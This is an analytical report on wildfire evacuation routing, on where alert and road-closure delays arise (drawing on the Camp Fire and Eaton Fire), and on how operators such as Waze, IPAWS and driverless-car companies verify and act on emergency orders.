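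| Share of drivers with live rerouting | Most vehicles inside the fire's edge | Hours until all vehicles reached safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 943 | 3.2 |
| 15% (the baseline, from surveys of past evacuees) | 782 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 381 | 2.1 |
| 100% | 86 | 1.2 |

This result is consistent with the idea that shared advice causes jams, because the drivers in this simulation didn't all get the same detour. The software updated their routes every ten seconds using traffic speeds from the previous twenty, so when one street filled up, it sent the next car down another. The Berkeley hills also have many small roads leading down to safety, whereas US-460 had one narrow bypass. The simulation blocked no roads and gave the software nearly perfect traffic data, so the real-world benefit would surely be smaller.

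The effect of rerouting also depended on the phone network. With half the drivers rerouting, losing live data after 30 minutes raised the peak from 381 vehicles to 474. Losing it after six minutes raised the peak to 979, slightly worse than with no rerouting, because the software last chose routes before the queues had formed.

Some towns have few alternative routes. Chen, Shafi and Chen (2020), in *Simulation Pipeline for Traffic Evacuation in Urban Areas*, modelled Paradise, the California town that the 2018 Camp Fire destroyed, and Mill Valley, which has a similar risk. Both have road networks shaped like trees, so live routing mainly helps to balance traffic between the exits. If fire closes an exit, a simulated car with a fixed route gets stuck there, while one that can reroute turns back for another exit if a path exists. But the main bottlenecks were intersections on the arterial roads,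 and a routing app can't increase their capacity. Lahaina, in Hawaii, also had too few ways out when it burned. *Macroscopic Traffic Flow Network Modeling For Wildfire Evacuation* (2026) describes traffic from one neighbourhood there funnelling towards two streets and slowing heavily.

When there is spare road, spreading drivers out seems to help, even if nobody plans it. Yuan, Han and colleagues simulated two evacuations in *Does Non-Compliance with Route/Destination Assignment Compromise Evacuation Efficiency?* and found that traffic cleared more efficiently when some drivers ignored their assigned routes, because they used parallel streets that the plan had neglected. In *A Simulation-Based Framework for Leveraging Shared Autonomous Vehicles to Enhance Disaster Evacuations* (2025), shared driverless cars spread out by design. With roads closed, they drove further on average but emptied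 the network sooner.

A navigation platform could also limit how many vehicles it sends onto a detour, which is the subject of *Controlling Detour Vehicle Volume for Stable Congestion Mitigation in Route Guidance Systems* (Kitano and Yoshihiro, 2024). On US-460, this might mean sending about 300 cars an hour down the bypass, which is all it can carry, and keeping the rest on the highway. Some drivers would then get a slower route than the app could have found them, which is a problem for a product that sells fast routes, and Cornacchia and colleagues point out that the services can't make drivers comply. An agency can't request such a limit through Waze's closure format, which has fields for the road drivers must avoid but none for the road they should take instead or how many cars that road can carry.

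## How long each step takes

In Robinson and Khattak's simulated hurricane evacuation, advice about a detour came too late for drivers already in the queue. A road closure has the same weakness, because it only helps people who have not yet turned onto the road. Its latency, counted from the start of the hazard to the first driver who goes another way, has seven parts:

latency = detection + decision + writing + wait for the next poll + processing + refresh on the phone + response of the driver

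These parts roughly follow the channel's steps up to the changed route, with a separate part for the time a finished record waits for the platform to fetch it. For a driverless car, the last part is the time the vehicle needs to change course.

### Polling and pushing

Polling means fetching a file at fixed intervals to see whether it has changed. If Waze fetches a county's feed at 3:00, 3:05 and 3:10, a closure posted at 3:01 waits four minutes, and one posted at 3:04 waits one. If closures are equally likely to be posted at any moment, the average wait is P/2, where P is the polling interval. The longest wait is P, for a closure posted just after a fetch. Cutting the interval from five minutes to one would shorten the average wait by two minutes and the longest by four.

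When one polled system feeds another, their delays add up. Esri merges its agencies' closures every 15 minutes, which adds an average of seven and a half minutes to the delay from a mapping company's own polling.

Waze fetches feeds every few minutes and tells agencies that a closure may then take several more minutes to appear in the app. Waze's *Configuration du flux* says that an agency can ask for a different interval, and warns that a firewall that blocks visitors by country or address can stop the fetching. If an employee enters a closure in Waze's map editor instead, it doesn't have to wait for the next fetch and should appear almost immediately. But entering 30 streets by hand may well take longer than using the feed.

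Here is the whole sum for the Alder Canyon closure, with the first three figures borrowed from two real fires described below.

| Step | Minutes | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | 19 | Camp Fire, first emergency call to first engine in sight of the fire |
| Decision | 11 | Camp Fire, engine in sight to first evacuation order |
| Writing and relaying | 25 | Eaton Fire, commanders' direction to alert sent |
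| Wait for the next poll | 2.5 | Half of an assumed five-minute interval |
| Processing, and refresh on the phone | 5 | Assumed, for Waze's "several minutes" |
| Response of the driver | 1 | Assumed |
| Total | 63.5 | |

Polling, processing and refresh together take 7.5 minutes, about 12% of the total. Entering the closure in the editor would cut the total to about 56 minutes, provided the typing took no longer.

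The alternative to polling is to push, where the sender transmits each change as soon as it exists. Wireless Emergency Alerts, the loud messages that US authorities send to every phone in an area, work this way. For the FCC's *September 2022 WEA Performance Exercise* (2023), 37 emergency agencies sent test alerts, and nearly 10,000 people reported when theirs arrived. A quarter of them received the alert within a minute of its reaching the federal alert gateway, and half within two minutes. But the mean delay was 7.6 minutes, because one person in ten waited 24 minutes or more and one in a hundred waited over an hour and a half.

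The median alert crossed each of the three national carriers' systems in under a second, so the phone networks did not cause the long waits. Participants timed the alerts themselves, so the long waits probably include people who didn't look at their phones. McBride, Sumy and colleagues (2023), in *Latency and geofence testing of wireless emergency alerts*, compared phones in a controlled test in Oakland with reports from San Diego County residents and found median delivery times of 6 to 12 seconds. These times probably measure the channel itself better, while the FCC's figures better reflect when people learn something from an alert.

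Pushing also has weaknesses. About 9% of the FCC's volunteers inside the target areas never got the alert. If a system fails to fetch a feed, it gets the closure at the next fetch because the file still holds it, but a lost push message never arrives unless the sender expects a confirmation and resends the message when none comes. Alerts also reached people outside the target area, at a median distance of about three miles from it. That is a nuisance for a warning, but a road closure that extended three miles too far could block the detours as well.

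### The Camp Fire, November 8, 2018

*A Case Study of the Camp Fire* (Maranghides, Link and colleagues, 2023) uses radio logs, emergency calls and interviews with responders to reconstruct the morning Paradise burned. The study was done for NIST, the US government's standards institute. The fire killed 85 people.

The first emergency call came at 6:25 a.m., and the crew of the first fire engine saw the fire at 6:44. At 6:55 the incident commander, the officer in charge of the response, asked for the evacuation of Pulga, the nearest settlement. Three minutes later firefighters saw flames in the hills above it. The sheriff's office started making automated calls to Pulga's residents at 7:13.

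Fire reached the edge of Concow, the next community, at 6:45. At 7:04 the county's emergency command center told the commander about a possible second fire there, and he sent engines to look. He asked for an evacuation warning at 7:22 and an evacuation order at 7:37. By 7:50 the fire had trapped people on two of Concow's roads.

In Paradise, the commander asked for a warning along the east side of Pentz Road at 7:32 and for an order at 7:46. The first fire in town started at 7:49, and the automated calls began at 7:57. For the west side, the warning came at 7:55, the order at 8:01 and the calls at 8:32.

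The agencies then lost track of what the others were doing. At 8:03 the command center told the Paradise police that the entire town had to leave, and officers and emergency operators immediately began passing this on. The commander had not asked for that, and apparently nobody told him. At 8:49 he was still requesting orders for parts of town that police had been evacuating for 46 minutes. At 8:14 the town posted on Facebook that the rest of Paradise was only under a warning, and it did not post that every zone had to leave until 12:48.

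The automated calls reached few people directly, because residents had to sign up for them and someone answered at only 31% of the numbers tried. Maranghides and colleagues calculate that leaving upper Pentz Road would take at least 33 minutes after the order, with 11 minutes until the first call and 22 minutes of driving in normal traffic. They call this minimum unrealistic because it allows no time for packing or traffic jams. Fire overran cars on Pentz Road 59 minutes after the order.

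### West Altadena, January 8, 2025

Los Angeles County hired the consulting firm McChrystal Group to review its alerts during the Eaton and Palisades fires of January 2025. The firm's *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025) counts 51 evacuation notices for the Palisades Fire and 158 for the Eaton Fire. The most disputed notices were for the part of Altadena west of Lake Avenue, where all but one of the Eaton Fire's 19 victims died, according to LAist.

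The Eaton Fire started at 6:18 p.m. on January 7. According to the extract from the review that Los Angeles County published, wind grounded all aircraft at 6:45, and the county's Office of Emergency Management sent a first advisory at 6:48. At 7:26 commanders directed the office to send the first evacuation orders. The county kept adding zones during the evening, but none west of Lake Avenue. Callers reported fire there from 10:50 p.m., although none of the addresses they gave appears in the state's damage records.

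The first confirmed building fire west of Lake Avenue was at 12:55 a.m. Commanders had no clear report from the field until 83 minutes later, at 2:18, when a crew radioed that the fire was moving west along the foothills. About 42 minutes after that, at about 3:00, commanders directed the emergency office to send orders and warnings. The office sent them at 3:25, about 25 minutes later.

A second consultancy, Citygate, concluded that the orders were not late. Los Angeles County Fire Department's *County of Los Angeles Fire Department Releases Independent Investigation Findings* (2026) summarises Citygate's findings that commanders acted immediately on the 2:18 report and that the orders went out well before the main fire front crossed Lake Avenue at about 5:13. The fire department commissioned the investigation, and 42 minutes is long for an immediate response, though commanders may have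 spent that time choosing zones.

The bigger problem is using the fire front as the yardstick. Embers travel ahead of the front, and a building had already been burning for two and a half hours when the order went out. FSRI's *New Report Shows Fire Shifted Toward West Altadena Hours Before Official Accounts* (2025), a press article on a report commissioned by the state, says the fire was heading for the area earlier than officials had thought. These findings are compatible because the commanders seem to have acted on what they knew but learned it late.

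New evidence has since weakened one accusation. The original review reported that field staff remembered suggesting an evacuation of the foothills all the way through Altadena shortly before midnight. In May 2026, McChrystal Group's *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026) amended that passage after text messages from 11:30 and 11:32 p.m. were found. The messages named only two zones, both of which already had evacuation orders.

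The last 25 minutes were typical of alerts during these fires. Associated Press' *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources* (2025) reports that passing a decision on to the public took 20 to 30 minutes, compared with 30 to 60 under the county's previous system. According to an opinion piece in Government Technology, commanders made a decision, someone wrote it down, someone else phoned or texted it on, and staff typed it into the alert system. The piece says these steps added at least 30 minutes to every alert, which slightly overstates the delay for the west Altadena alert. Carrier Management reported that only four employees had training on the new alert software when the fires began. The head of the company that supplies the software told shareholders that no technical error had caused the delay, according to FireRescue1. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but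 nothing in the county's timeline contradicts him.

### Is the decision the slow part?

It is only partly right to conclude from these timelines that human decisions take most of the time and that data transmission, and therefore faster software, hardly matters.

| Area | Warning or field report | Order | First mass calls or alert | Minutes to decide | Minutes to relay and send |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
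| Pulga | 6:44 a.m. | 6:55 a.m. | 7:13 a.m. | 11 | 18 |
| Paradise, east of Pentz Road | 7:32 a.m. | 7:46 a.m. | 7:57 a.m. | 14 | 11 |
| Paradise, west of Pentz Road | 7:55 a.m. | 8:01 a.m. | 8:32 a.m. | 6 | 31 |
| Paradise, Zone 1 | 8:01 a.m. | 8:49 a.m. | 4:17 p.m. | 48 | 448 |
| West Altadena | 2:18 a.m. | about 3:00 a.m. | 3:25 a.m. | about 42 | about 25 |

In three of the five cases, relaying and sending the order took longer than deciding on it. Some of the decision times are also too high, because a commander who has issued a warning may reasonably wait to see where the fire goes. Most of the relay time goes to people making phone calls and typing, which an agency can speed up without rushing anyone's judgement.

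The table leaves out detection, which took 83 minutes in west Altadena, longer than the decision and the relay together. Better decision procedures would not have helped commanders who didn't know where the fire was. The Los Angeles County Fire Department has since adopted one satellite service for tracking fires and is testing another, for nights when aircraft can't fly.

Transmission can also fail badly. Zone 1 had received a call with a warning at 8:43 a.m., and police were already evacuating it, but the calls with the order came more than seven hours later. Maranghides and colleagues suggest that the number of earlier calls may have delayed those to the later zones. The sheriff's system attempted 28,162 calls in 93 minutes, or about 300 a minute, and had to dial many numbers more than once. Seventeen cell towers also failed at some point during the fire. The authorities did not use a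 wireless alert, which goes to all phones in an area at once. It would have avoided the queue, but not the problem of failed towers.

When people act quickly, polling becomes the bottleneck. Suppose an officer is already at the Alder Canyon barrier and can publish a prepared closure from a phone. Deciding and writing might take two minutes. Polling, processing and refresh still take 7.5 minutes, and the driver takes one. The total latency is then 10.5 minutes, about 70% of it from the data channel. A file fetched every five minutes also could not reliably meet California's two-minute limit for driverless-car companies.

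### Lifting the order

Lifting an order also takes time, because it involves the same steps. Someone has to find out that the road is safe, decide to open it and update the record, and then the change is picked up at the next poll. If crews clear Alder Canyon at 2:00 p.m. and an employee updates the feed at 2:20, the app keeps drivers away until some time between 2:25 and 2:30.

This delay sends a few people on a detour on an ordinary day, but during an evacuation it can leave them without a way out. Four main roads lead out of Paradise, and fire closed at least two of them at the same time for a total of more than four hours between 8:00 a.m. and 2:15 p.m., or 68% of that period. The roads closed and reopened as the fire moved. An app that registered a reopening half an hour late would have kept sending people to the jammed roads, or shown them no route.

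Setting a closure's end time in advance removes the transmission delay, because the platform already has the time, but the agency has to guess it. The agency could set the end an hour ahead and keep extending it, so that a forgotten closure lasts an hour at most. This requires someone to be there to extend it. On the morning of the Camp Fire, the fire drove Paradise's emergency operations center and police dispatchers out of town. If the closures had needed hourly renewal, some would probably have lapsed then. For a wildfire, it seems safer to set a late end time and name a person responsible for lifting the closure early.

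There is less evidence on lifting evacuation orders than on issuing them. Maranghides and colleagues collected data on the first 24 hours of the Camp Fire. Los Angeles County left the return of residents to a second review, listed in its *Eaton & Palisades Fires After-Action Reviews and Reports*.

### What preparation buys

Before the Camp Fire, Butte County had divided Paradise and neighbouring Magalia into 33 named zones, so the commander could order an evacuation over the radio by reading out three numbers. When he used directions instead, he initially put the Pentz Road warning on the wrong side of the road, and later requested "everything west of that", leaving others to work out which zones he meant. Neither slip seems to have done much harm, since the recipients knew the plan, but software would have taken him literally or rejected the request.

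The planners assumed that residents would leave a few zones at a time. When everyone had to leave at once, the roads jammed, and no zone map could have prevented that.

An agency can also draft the orders in advance. A county could store a closure for each canyon road, check that Waze matches it to the right segments, and leave only the start and end times blank. The county would then find any line drawn in the wrong direction before an emergency. If drafting ahead and a shorter chain of phone calls cut the writing and relaying from 25 minutes to 5, the latency in the earlier example would fall from 63.5 minutes to 43.5. Eliminating polling, processing and refresh would save only 7.5 minutes.

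Practice probably helps, but it is hard to say how much. More than 100 responders took part in an evacuation drill in Paradise in 2016. Maranghides and colleagues consider the drill essential to how quickly agencies passed on the commander's orders, but they had no town that hadn't held a drill to compare it with. A sheriff's representative at the command post also helped, getting the order for one Pentz Road zone to the sheriff's office in an estimated one to three minutes. Even so, calls to Pentz Road began 11 to 31 minutes after the orders, which is not obviously better than the 20 to 30 minutes in Los Angeles.

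Delegating authority in advance can save the most time. The command center in Butte County did not wait for the commander, so much of Paradise got its evacuation order 46 minutes before he asked for it. One drawback was the contradictory messages that morning.

McChrystal Group found that Los Angeles County's rules on who decides about warnings and orders were unclear and contradictory. The county code authorizes the emergency office to issue alerts, according to *Implementing After Action Report Recommendations* (Nicchitta, 2025), but the office received no directions for the Eaton Fire between 1:12 and 3:00 a.m. and sent no alerts. Acting alone might not have improved the result, because the office had no better information about the fire than the commanders did. It had 37 budgeted posts for a county with 88 cities, and Nicchitta, the county's acting chief executive, proposed expanding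 it over three years from 2026.

An office that is allowed to act alone also needs a way to catch its own mistakes. The hand-offs delayed the west Altadena order, but they also gave several people a chance to notice an error. Later that week, the county sent a mistaken evacuation alert.

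## How an operator knows that an order is real

Los Angeles County sent a mistaken alert at 3:56 p.m. on January 9, 2025, according to its letter to Congress (Los Angeles County, 2025). The alert was meant for people near the Kenneth Fire but went to the entire county, nearly 10 million people (Office of Congressman Robert Garcia, *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire*, 2025). No check along the way stopped it, because the county really had sent it and is authorized to alert people anywhere within its borders.

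An operator that receives an order has to check whether the sender is genuine (authentication), whether the sender is entitled to give this order for this area and purpose (authorisation), and whether the content is correct. Neither authentication nor authorisation establishes that the content is correct. This is the hardest of the three to check from a distance, because the operator usually knows less about the emergency than the sender does.

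### What the existing channels check

An agency that sends closures to Waze as a feed can protect the file with a username and password, according to Waze's *Feed Setup*. Because the password only identifies Waze to the agency's server, Waze relies on the file's address as evidence that the agency wrote the closures. It fetches the file from the address the agency registered, normally over HTTPS, which uses a certificate to show that the server belongs to that address. Anyone who breaks into the server can therefore add a false closure, and Waze will fetch it along with the real ones. Waze wants notice before an agency adds a region to its feed, which suggests that it may tie each feed to an area.

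For an evacuation zone, Waze tells the agency to write from its organisation's email address. That is weaker evidence, because an attacker who takes over one employee's mailbox can write from the same address. Criminals have sent technology companies forged emergency requests for customer data in the names of police forces, some from hijacked police accounts, and some companies handed over the data. Such requests ask a company to act before it sees a court order, and thousands of police forces can send them, so no employee can recognise every sender. Waze's later form, which asks for a link to the official source, is a real improvement because a forger would also have to alter the agency's public website.

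*The Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS)*, a Congressional Research Service report, describes IPAWS as a gateway between the authorities that write alerts and the networks that deliver them. To join, an authority has its staff take a two-hour online course, obtains compatible software and signs an agreement with the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs the system and issues the authority a digital certificate. In 2015 FEMA emailed the certificate and gave the password by phone, according to its *IPAWS Adoption Checklist* (2015), so intercepting the email alone was not enough to use the certificate.

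At that point the authority can exchange messages with other authorities, but it needs a second approval to alert the public. On FEMA's *Application for IPAWS Public Alerting Authority* (2019), it lists the types of alert it wants to send and the code of each county it covers. A state official must sign the application unless the applicant is a tribal government. FEMA then enters the permissions into the gateway. The authority must also send a practice message every month. If it misses three in a row, it loses live access until it completes one, according to FEMA's *Alerting Authorities*.

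The certificate lets the authority sign its alerts. The authority's software computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the message, and encrypts it with a private key that only the authority should have. The receiver decrypts the hash with the matching public key and compares it with a hash of the message that arrived. If the two match, someone with the private key signed this message, and nobody has altered it since. IPAWS has more than 2,000 authorities, according to the FCC's *Wireless Emergency Alerts; the Emergency Alert System* (2026), and keeps their public keys. It then signs every alert itself, so a radio station needs only IPAWS's public key to check it.

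US rules require stations to reject an alert with an invalid signature but allow them to broadcast one with no signature. A forger is therefore better off leaving the signature out than faking it. In June 2026 the FCC, the US communications regulator, proposed closing this gap for alerts that arrive over the internet.

Standard Operating Procedure 303 governs a more drastic order, the shutdown of mobile phone service. After the London bombings of July 2005, US authorities cut off service in four New York tunnels without warning the carriers or the public. This caused disorder just when people most needed to communicate, according to *Termination of Cellular Networks During Emergency Situations*, a report by NSTAC, which advises the president on telecommunications. NSTAC asked for a process that would let the government "speak with one voice", and federal officials approved SOP 303 in March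 2006.

Under SOP 303, the decision to shut down service belongs to a state's homeland security adviser, that adviser's designee, or the operations center of the Department of Homeland Security. The request goes to a federal office, the National Coordinating Center. Its staff verify the request, ask the requester a series of questions to determine whether the shutdown is necessary, and notify the carriers in the area. A similar process restores service. Carriers deal with one office, so they don't have to recognise officials from 50 states.

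The quality of the verification is hard to judge because the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has kept much of the procedure secret. EPIC, a privacy group, requested the text in 2012 and won in a district court in 2013, but an appeals court reversed that ruling in 2015. According to the Department of Justice's *Elec. Privacy Info. Center v. DHS* (2015), DHS argued that people could copy the verification methods and pose as the officials involved. That argument is a little worrying, because a digital signature stays secure even when everyone knows how it works, since a forger still lacks the private key. If reading SOP 303 is enough to defeat the verification, it probably depends on secrets such as code words and phone numbers.

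The procedure also doesn't stop officials who bypass it. In 2011, officials of BART, the San Francisco area's rail system, cut off mobile service inside four stations for three hours during a protest, apparently without using SOP 303. Nobody doubted who the officials were, but people questioned whether they had the right to cut off service.

| Channel | Is the sender genuine? | Is the sender entitled? | Is the content correct? |
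| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waze closure feed | File comes from the registered address | Waze has accepted the agency as a partner | Software compares the closure with the map and with traffic |
| Waze evacuation zone | Organisation's email address, later a form | Judgement of Waze's staff | Link to the official source, in the later form |
| IPAWS | Digital signature | Permissions by alert type and area | No check |
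| SOP 303 | Verification by a federal office | Short list of officials | Questions to the requester |

### Genuine senders, false content

At 8:07 a.m. on January 13, 2018, during a drill, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency warned the state that a ballistic missile was on its way and that the warning was not a drill. *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (McGinnis, 2018), a statement to a Senate committee on behalf of the FCC, explains how this happened. The night supervisor ran the exercise during the change of shifts. The day supervisor thought it was only for the night shift and was not in the room. The recording that opened the exercise included the word "exercise" three times, but it also included the text of a live alert. One employee mistook the recording for a real warning and sent the alert.

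The officer who sent the false missile alert was the only one who believed the threat was real, so requiring a second officer to confirm it would have stopped him. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error* reports that his agency had no such requirement. The networks worked as intended, and all four national carriers transmitted the alert within seconds. McGinnis points out that the system gives carriers no discretion to question an alert.

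The agency told the governor at 8:09 that the alert was false and posted a denial on social media at 8:20. The governor reposted it at 8:24 and blamed the delay on not knowing his Twitter password, according to MPR News (2018). The correction over the alert system came at 8:45. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* confirms that this was 38 minutes after the alert. The agency's checklist had no step for correcting a false alert.

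Los Angeles County reacted much faster, cancelling its alert within 2 minutes and 47 seconds and sending a corrected message 20 minutes later. The cause was also different. Staff had selected the right area, but the polygon marking it didn't reach IPAWS's wireless channel, possibly because of a network disruption, so the alert went to the whole county. The county knows of nothing unusual on the screen at the time, so a second person would presumably have approved the alert too.

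Genasys, which supplies the software, could not reproduce the error. It added a warning that appears before any county-wide alert, which should help whatever the cause was. A gateway that rejected alerts missing a required polygon would be safer still. The sender would lose a minute resending the alert, but 10 million people would not get an evacuation warning meant for one neighbourhood.

Some phones kept receiving old alerts for days after the alert was cancelled. Federal partners told the county that cell equipment had probably stored the messages and sent them once its power returned. Garcia's report instead attributes the problem to overloaded networks, long alert durations and the lack of unique identifiers. The FCC has since found that each carrier assigns its own number to the same alert, so a phone that moves between networks may treat it as new, and the agency proposes a universal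 number.

On May 29, 2025, Google Maps acted on road closures that no authority seems to have ordered. Engadget's *Google Maps falsely told drivers in Germany that roads across the country* (2025) reports that the app showed closed roads all over Germany at the start of a public holiday, and that drivers looking for other routes caused jams. Particle.news' *Phantom Road Closures Appear on Google Maps Across Germany and Europe* adds that the error extended to the Netherlands and Belgium, and that police in several places confirmed that the closures did not exist. A copy of Google's notice to developers, in IsDown's *Outage in Google Maps* (2025), covers only the state of North Rhine-Westphalia, where the problem lasted about three hours, and offers no workaround.

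Google said that it was investigating the error and that its map data comes from outside providers, public authorities and other sources, according to Proto Thema's *How a Google Maps error caused chaos on Germany's roads* (2025). A supplier may have sent bad data, or Google may have garbled good data. Without knowing which happened, we can't say what check would have prevented the error.

In a smaller but longer case the following March, Google Maps wrongly showed the southbound A3 motorway near Wiesbaden as closed for more than half a day, and rush-hour traffic diverted into the city, according to the City of Wiesbaden's *False Report Circulated for Hours*. The head of the city's transportation department called Google's response time baffling. Comparing closures with traffic, as Waze does, should catch many errors like this, but drivers who obey a false closure remove some of the traffic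 that would reveal it. An authority therefore needs a quick way to tell the operator that a road is open, as well as a way to close one.

### Attacks on the channel

CodeRED was a commercial service that local governments across the United States used to send alerts to their own subscribers and through IPAWS. California's emergency office used it to send Los Angeles County's wireless alerts for three weeks in January 2025, while Genasys fixed its software. That November, criminals broke into CodeRED. SecurityWeek reported their claim that they had entered on November 1 and encrypted its files on November 10. Beltrami County's *CodeRED Decommissioned* (2025) confirms that customers lost access on November 10.

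IPAWS then disconnected the authorities that used CodeRED, according to the City of Fort Worth's *Emergency Management & Communications Alert* (2025). In its 2015 checklist, FEMA tells authorities to have their software provider load their credentials into the alerting software. If CodeRED's customers had done that, the attackers could have obtained the credentials to sign alerts in every customer's name, and a valid signature would not have shown who had used those credentials.

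The disconnection was probably right, and none of the public notices mentions a forged alert, but it also blocked genuine alerts. Dozens of agencies went without CodeRED for about two weeks, according to CyberScoop's *Crisis24 shuts down emergency notification system in wake of ransomware attack*. On November 21, Stanton County EMA's *Local Wireless Emergency Alerts Are Unavailable* (2025) told residents that the county could not send wireless evacuation notices, although National Weather Service alerts still worked. Fort Worth had a backup and could still send alerts. The owner, Crisis24, permanently shut down the old platform and moved customers to a new one. Some user accounts were missing from the new platform because the latest usable backup dated from March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber-Attack Disrupts OnSolve CodeRED Emergency Notification System*.

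The FCC's *Modernization of the Nation's Alerting Systems* (2026) recounts how other attackers took over equipment at radio stations in 2025 and 2026 and broadcast alert tones along with an offensive song. They didn't need a key because they fed the sound directly into the broadcast, where no signature check applied. Many stations had never changed the factory password on their alert equipment. One broadcasting group found 730 stations' servers where anyone on the internet could reach the alert device's login page. In June 2026 the FCC adopted rules that require long passwords or an equivalent, prompt security updates, and a firewall or similar barrier.

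### What a check costs

Every check delays or blocks some real orders. Digital signatures seem to do this rarely. In a nationwide test in 2023, 23 of 20,682 broadcasters and other participants reported a problem with the signature, or about one in 900. But one mistake at the gateway can affect everyone at once. Radio World's *FEMA Says Expired Digital Certificate Caused Monday's EAS Test Error* describes a genuine test message that failed because FEMA had let a certificate expire, a problem it had already promised to address in 2023. FEMA had earlier advised stations that logged no failure to make sure their signature check was on.

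Signatures take longer to send in the older part of the alert system, where stations pass messages to each other as sound. A signature would add 8.6 seconds, probably at every station along the chain, so four stations in a row would add about 34 seconds.

Checks that involve a person take minutes. Suppose a platform receives an order to close a busy road, and one such message in a hundred is false. A false closure costs $20,000 an hour, because 1,000 drivers an hour each lose time worth $20. Each minute's delay in applying a true closure costs $500, because drivers keep heading towards the danger. Phoning the agency takes ten minutes and exposes nine false orders in ten. These numbers are hypothetical, but the method works with any others:

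expected loss, no check = q × F

expected loss, phoning first = q × (1 − c) × F + (1 − q) × t × d

Here q is the probability that the order is false, F is the total damage a false order does, c is the share of false orders that the call exposes, t is the length of the check in minutes, and d is the cost of delaying a true order by one minute. The platform could also apply the order immediately and call to check it while it is in force. If the call shows that the order is false, the order will have done only ten minutes of damage, about $3,300.

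| Type of order | Damage if false | No check | Phone first | Apply, then phone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closure that expires after one hour | $20,000 | $200 | $4,970 | $50 |
| Closure that lasts three days | $1,440,000 | $14,400 | $6,390 | $1,470 |
| Order that does permanent damage at once | $1,000,000 | $10,000 | $5,950 | $10,000 |

For the one-hour closure, phoning first costs about 25 times as much as not checking, almost entirely because it delays the 99 true orders. For the three-day closure, phoning first costs less than half as much as not checking. The evidence and the cost of delay are the same in both cases, and only the length of the closure differs. The two options cost the same when a false closure would do $550,000 of damage, which would take 27.5 hours.

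For both closures, it is best to apply the order first and then phone to confirm it, because a false closure that lasts ten minutes does little harm. If the damage is immediate and permanent, the call comes too late. This may explain why SOP 303 includes questions about whether the shutdown is necessary, while IPAWS passes alerts on without any. Cutting off a phone network can stop someone from calling an ambulance, and restoring service an hour later doesn't undo that.

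The weak point of the calculation is q, the share of false orders, which nobody knows and which depends on the operator's own policy. If attackers learn that a platform applies one-hour closures without checking, they will send more false ones. Even so, accepting these closures unchecked is better than phoning first unless more than about 22% of them are false. An attacker could also renew a false closure every hour, so the weaker check should cover only the first hour.

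### Fitting the check to the order

A platform could therefore apply a signed closure immediately for one hour and have an employee phone the agency in that time. If the agency confirms the closure, the platform can extend it to the late end time that is safer for a wildfire. The employee should use the phone number in the platform's own records, since a forger can put any number in the message.

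If nobody answers, the platform shouldn't treat that as a sign of forgery, because emergency lines are more likely to be busy or down during a real fire, and the dispatchers may have had to flee, as they did in Paradise. It seems better to renew the closure for another hour and keep calling, at least if nothing else casts doubt on the order.

Two-person approval catches a different error, in which a genuine official makes a mistake. It is easy when the second person is in the same room and harder at three in the morning. McGinnis recommends it for alerts that affect a large share of the population, which seems a sensible limit. One employee could close a street, but closing every road in a city would need two. The receiving side should measure how widely an order applies, because in Los Angeles the sender's screen showed the right area and the alert still went to the whole county.

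A public log of orders would let outsiders find errors that the sender and the operator missed. When residents of Los Angeles County reported old alerts on their phones, the county used an outside tracking system run by PBS, the public broadcaster, to confirm that no alert was still active. A log could also expose forgeries. The agency a forger impersonates is the most likely to notice, if it sees the order, so an operator could send a receipt to every contact it has on file for that agency. Officials might have to delay publishing an order for a network shutdown meant to stop a bomb, but they could later publish who ordered the shutdown and for how long without revealing how the carriers verified the order.

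Automatic expiry limits the damage when every other safeguard fails, including the message that should have cancelled the order. The sender must sign the expiry time along with the order. Otherwise someone could extend an old order, or record a genuine one and send it again later with its valid signature. The FCC is considering this problem for the older alert system. The codes in those alerts leave out the year, so a recording could pass for a new alert on the same date a year later. One remedy the FCC raises is to include the year in what is signed.

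## Driverless cars that must leave an emergency area

California has one of the few laws that plainly require the operator of an AI system to obey an authority within minutes. Since July 1, 2026, a police officer, firefighter or dispatcher there has been able to declare an area off limits to driverless cars in an emergency. The company running the cars then has two minutes to direct them to leave or avoid the area. Waze, by contrast, decides for itself how to treat an agency's road closure.

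### The stalled cars behind the rule

In January 2023, San Francisco's county transportation authority asked state regulators to refuse Waymo permission to run a citywide commercial service. Its letter described 911 calls about driverless cars that had stopped in traffic for minutes to hours, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing. The authority thought the calls covered only a fraction of the stops, since most stops happened late at night.

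That August, regulators let Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, carry paying passengers around the clock. Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews and frozen at intersections, and one had collided with a fire truck. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits, could only suspend or revoke them. It got Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily, though Cruise presumably knew it could lose its permits if it refused. Halving the fleet should roughly halve the number of blocked streets, but it doesn't clear a particular street when a fire engine needs to get through.

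In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the victim 20 feet. After claims that Cruise had paused its video of the crash before it showed the dragging, the DMV withdrew the company's permits to run cars without a driver, and Cruise never got them back.

The legislature responded to San Francisco's complaints with AB 1777. The bill became law in September 2024 but gave the companies until July 2026 to prepare, and the blackout happened before that date.

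On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one of them waited on hold for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally and demanded that the robotaxis leave the streets. The committee also reported that the cars ultimately completed their trips, but that can't be true of all of them, because SFCTA, the county transportation authority, counted at least 63 that someone had to retrieve by hand. SFCTA also found that Waymo cars had delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. It reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure probably counts stops, so a single car may be counted several times.

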